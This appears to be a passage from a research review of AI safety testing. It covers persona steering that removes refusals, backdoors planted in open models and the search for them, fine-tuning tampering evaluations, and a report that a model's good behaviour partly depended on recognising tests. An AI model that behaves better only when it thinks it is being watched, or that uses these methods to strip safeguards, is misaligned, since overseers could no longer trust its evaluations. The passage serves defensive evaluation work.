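The most dangerous personas also differed between prompting and steering. On Llama, a conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when the system prompt described it and 81.8% of the time when the researchers steered towards it, the highest rate of any steered persona. For a careless persona, the rate fell from 41.4% with prompting to 29.5% with steering. A partial explanation is that Llama's conscientiousness vector points against the refusal direction more than any other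 trait vector does, so steering the model to be more conscientious also makes it less likely to refuse.

To check whether the steering was simply stronger than the prompts, the researchers matched how strongly each method expressed the persona in answers to harmless questions. The two personas still changed places. At a quarter of the usual steering strength, Llama gave fewer unsafe answers than it did with prompts, but the order of the personas was still almost reversed. The main controls did not include random vectors of the same length, so some of Llama's 61.8% could come from disturbing the model in general.

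The study measured only harmful compliance, so its results don't show that the conscientious persona has a hidden malicious side. That persona's unsafe answers were coherent and orderly, as one might expect from a diligent assistant that has stopped refusing. Testers who start from a list of traits, like the 53 that Zeng and colleagues mapped, may miss the most harmful vector if they test only the traits that sound dangerous.

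Reasoning did not reliably protect models either. Across the two kinds of prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave unsafe answers 17.9% of the time and QwQ 32B 15.2%. Under steering four times as strong as in the main test, the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers 60.0% of the time with the conscientious and agreeable persona, while QwQ averaged 9.3% across personas. All the prompt tests ran at temperature 0, so even this comparison of methods did not test the effect of sampling.

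### Backdoors and random directions

A backdoor is a behaviour that training ties to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. It is an extreme and usually deliberate case of conditional misalignment. Someone who removes an open model's refusals could add a backdoor at the same time, and the people who download the model would have no easy way to tell.

Harabor and colleagues tested whether such users could protect themselves by steering. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For one method, they built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work to detect models with hidden bad behaviour. This direction worked no better than random ones. Without the random directions for comparison, the researchers could have concluded that the meaning of the six questions was what disabled a backdoor, when almost any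 direction would have worked as well.

No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need that direction. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, since a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph. Testers therefore have to read or score a steered model's full answers to know whether it still works.

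Finding a backdoor is difficult even with other methods. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) reports that some techniques can flag a tampered model, but none reliably brings out the hidden behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the easier problem of finding a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what it made the model do. They extended the search for high-impact vectors and compared the results with sparse autoencoder features. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. Finding nothing in a search of this kind is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

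### Tampering evaluations

A tampering evaluation lets the tester change a model's activations or weights and measures how easily harmful behaviour returns. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared this with testing through the model's input. They used five input attacks and six tampering attacks on models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. The success of the tampering attacks predicted the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back, and tended to overestimate it. Fine-tuning undid the best removal methods within 16 steps.

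This supports the argument that resistance to internal changes is stronger evidence than resistance to prompts. It seems to conflict with *Persona Non Grata*, in which steering greatly underestimated the harm that prompts could do in Gemma and Qwen. The results probably differ because Che and colleagues used several strong attacks, including fine-tuning, while Li, Yang and colleagues used one kind of steering that was not designed to produce harm. A model's resistance to a weak or badly aimed attack is weak evidence of how it responds to prompts. Che and colleagues' result also may not apply to changes of character, because they studied dangerous knowledge.

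A tampering evaluation for personas could adapt the method as follows:

1. Fine-tune several copies of the model on small harmful datasets from different fields, and the same number on harmless data in the same format. Several copies are necessary because, as Fraser and colleagues found, chance differences in training can change the result.
2. Stop at regular intervals and measure harmful compliance and unprompted misalignment separately.
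3. Repeat the harmless questions in contexts that resemble the training data, where Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that the usual questions had missed.
4. Record how many examples each copy needed to reach a chosen level of bad behaviour, and compare this with a model that did not have the same safety training.

The third step requires the tester to know what the model was trained on, which is often impossible for a model downloaded from the internet. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a method for this case that looks for new behaviours in a fine-tuned model's weights. The method needs only the open model that the fine-tuned one came from, not the training data.

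Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made a similar comparison one neuron at a time. They studied models deliberately given backdoors or emergent misalignment, and found that the neurons that differed from the original model's helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. An auditor could use these clues to choose the contexts for the third step. For example, if the changed neurons respond mainly to computer code, the auditor could ask the harmless questions within a coding task. In the same study, most methods for removing knowledge about cyberattacks seemed to hide it instead, which is consistent with how quickly Che and colleagues could restore such knowledge.

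### What developers have published

Developers have already used both steering and fine-tuning in their own tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic describes suppressing internal representations linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased in some of these experiments, which suggests that the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests depended partly on recognising them. Prompts can't easily replace steering here, because telling the model "this is not a test" may itself look like part of a test.

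Before OpenAI released its open GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The company concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the level it classes as high risk. The test was realistic because outsiders could fine-tune the open model in the same way after release. But it measured dangerous ability, so it does not show whether narrow fine-tuning would make the model hostile.

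Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes automated red-teaming, in which other models generate attacks on Gemini. This can cover far more prompts than people could write, but it works through the model's input, so it doesn't test steering or fine-tuning. All three documents date from 2025, so they are better evidence of which tests are practical at a large company than of what the companies do today.

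### Whether large internal changes matter

A common objection to steering tests is that ordinary users can't add a vector to a model's activations, so a failure under strong steering is little evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Grant and colleagues' finding that edited activations leave their normal range supports this objection. Hewitt's vector does too, since what a model does under strong steering may be unrelated to what it does under weak steering.

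The objection fails for open models, where anyone with the weights can steer the model. It is much stronger for closed models, where the tester needs a reason to think the model could reach the same state without steering. To check this, the tester can record how far ordinary conversations, long role-plays and unusual system prompts move the activations along the steering vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they range from −2 to 3. If the model turns hostile at 2.5, a user could plausibly cause that by prompting. If it turns hostile only at 30, the failure matters mainly if someone steals the weights or the developer itself steers the model. However, this comparison covers only one direction at a time, and steering can still put the model in an unnatural state while its position along that direction looks normal.

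The tester can also try to reproduce the behaviour without steering, using the steered answers as a guide to what to look for. Importance sampling can estimate how often the original model would give such answers. If the estimate is close to zero for many wordings of the question, the steered behaviour is poor evidence of a danger to ordinary users. A developer that offers steered or fine-tuned versions of its model should test those versions directly, since Xiong and colleagues found that even a steering vector for tidy formatting can weaken refusal.

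### A test plan for each kind of access

A full test should report harmful compliance, unprompted misalignment and coherence separately. The plan is cumulative, so anyone testing for a wider kind of access should also run the tests in the rows above.

| Access to cover | Tests to add | What it shows if the model misbehaves | What it shows if the model does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Many wordings of each question and many answers to each, at the service's own settings | Ordinary users can get this behaviour | The average rate on similar prompts is probably below 3/n |
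| API developer | The same prompts across the range of settings the API accepts, after a check that the settings work | The provider may need to restrict some settings | The settings tested are about as safe as the default, within the limits of the sample |
| Fine-tuning customer | Copies trained on harmful and matched harmless data, tested in ordinary contexts and in ones that resemble the training data | Customers can make the model harmful, and the harmless copies show whether the bad content was the cause | The amount and kind of data tried were not enough |
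| Holder of open weights | Removal of refusal, persona vectors and random vectors at several strengths, and longer fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights can get this behaviour, though it may never appear in ordinary use | The attacks tried do not work, but a better one might |
| The model's own developer | Importance sampling, a search for high-impact vectors, and the same tests on copies from earlier in training | How often the unaltered model is likely to misbehave, and at which stage of training the behaviour appeared | Misbehaviour of the kinds that the altered models produce is rare |

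If steering with random vectors causes as much harm as steering with a vector for cruelty, the model is fragile, but the tester has not found a cruel persona. Even if only the cruelty vector causes harm, the tester still has to find out whether the model can become cruel without steering.

Each test also needs a model that is known to misbehave. A tester could include a copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice, another with a planted backdoor, and a third with refusal removed. The people or judge models scoring the answers would not be told which model produced them. If the tests miss the bad behaviour in these copies, a clean result for the real model is little evidence that it behaves well.
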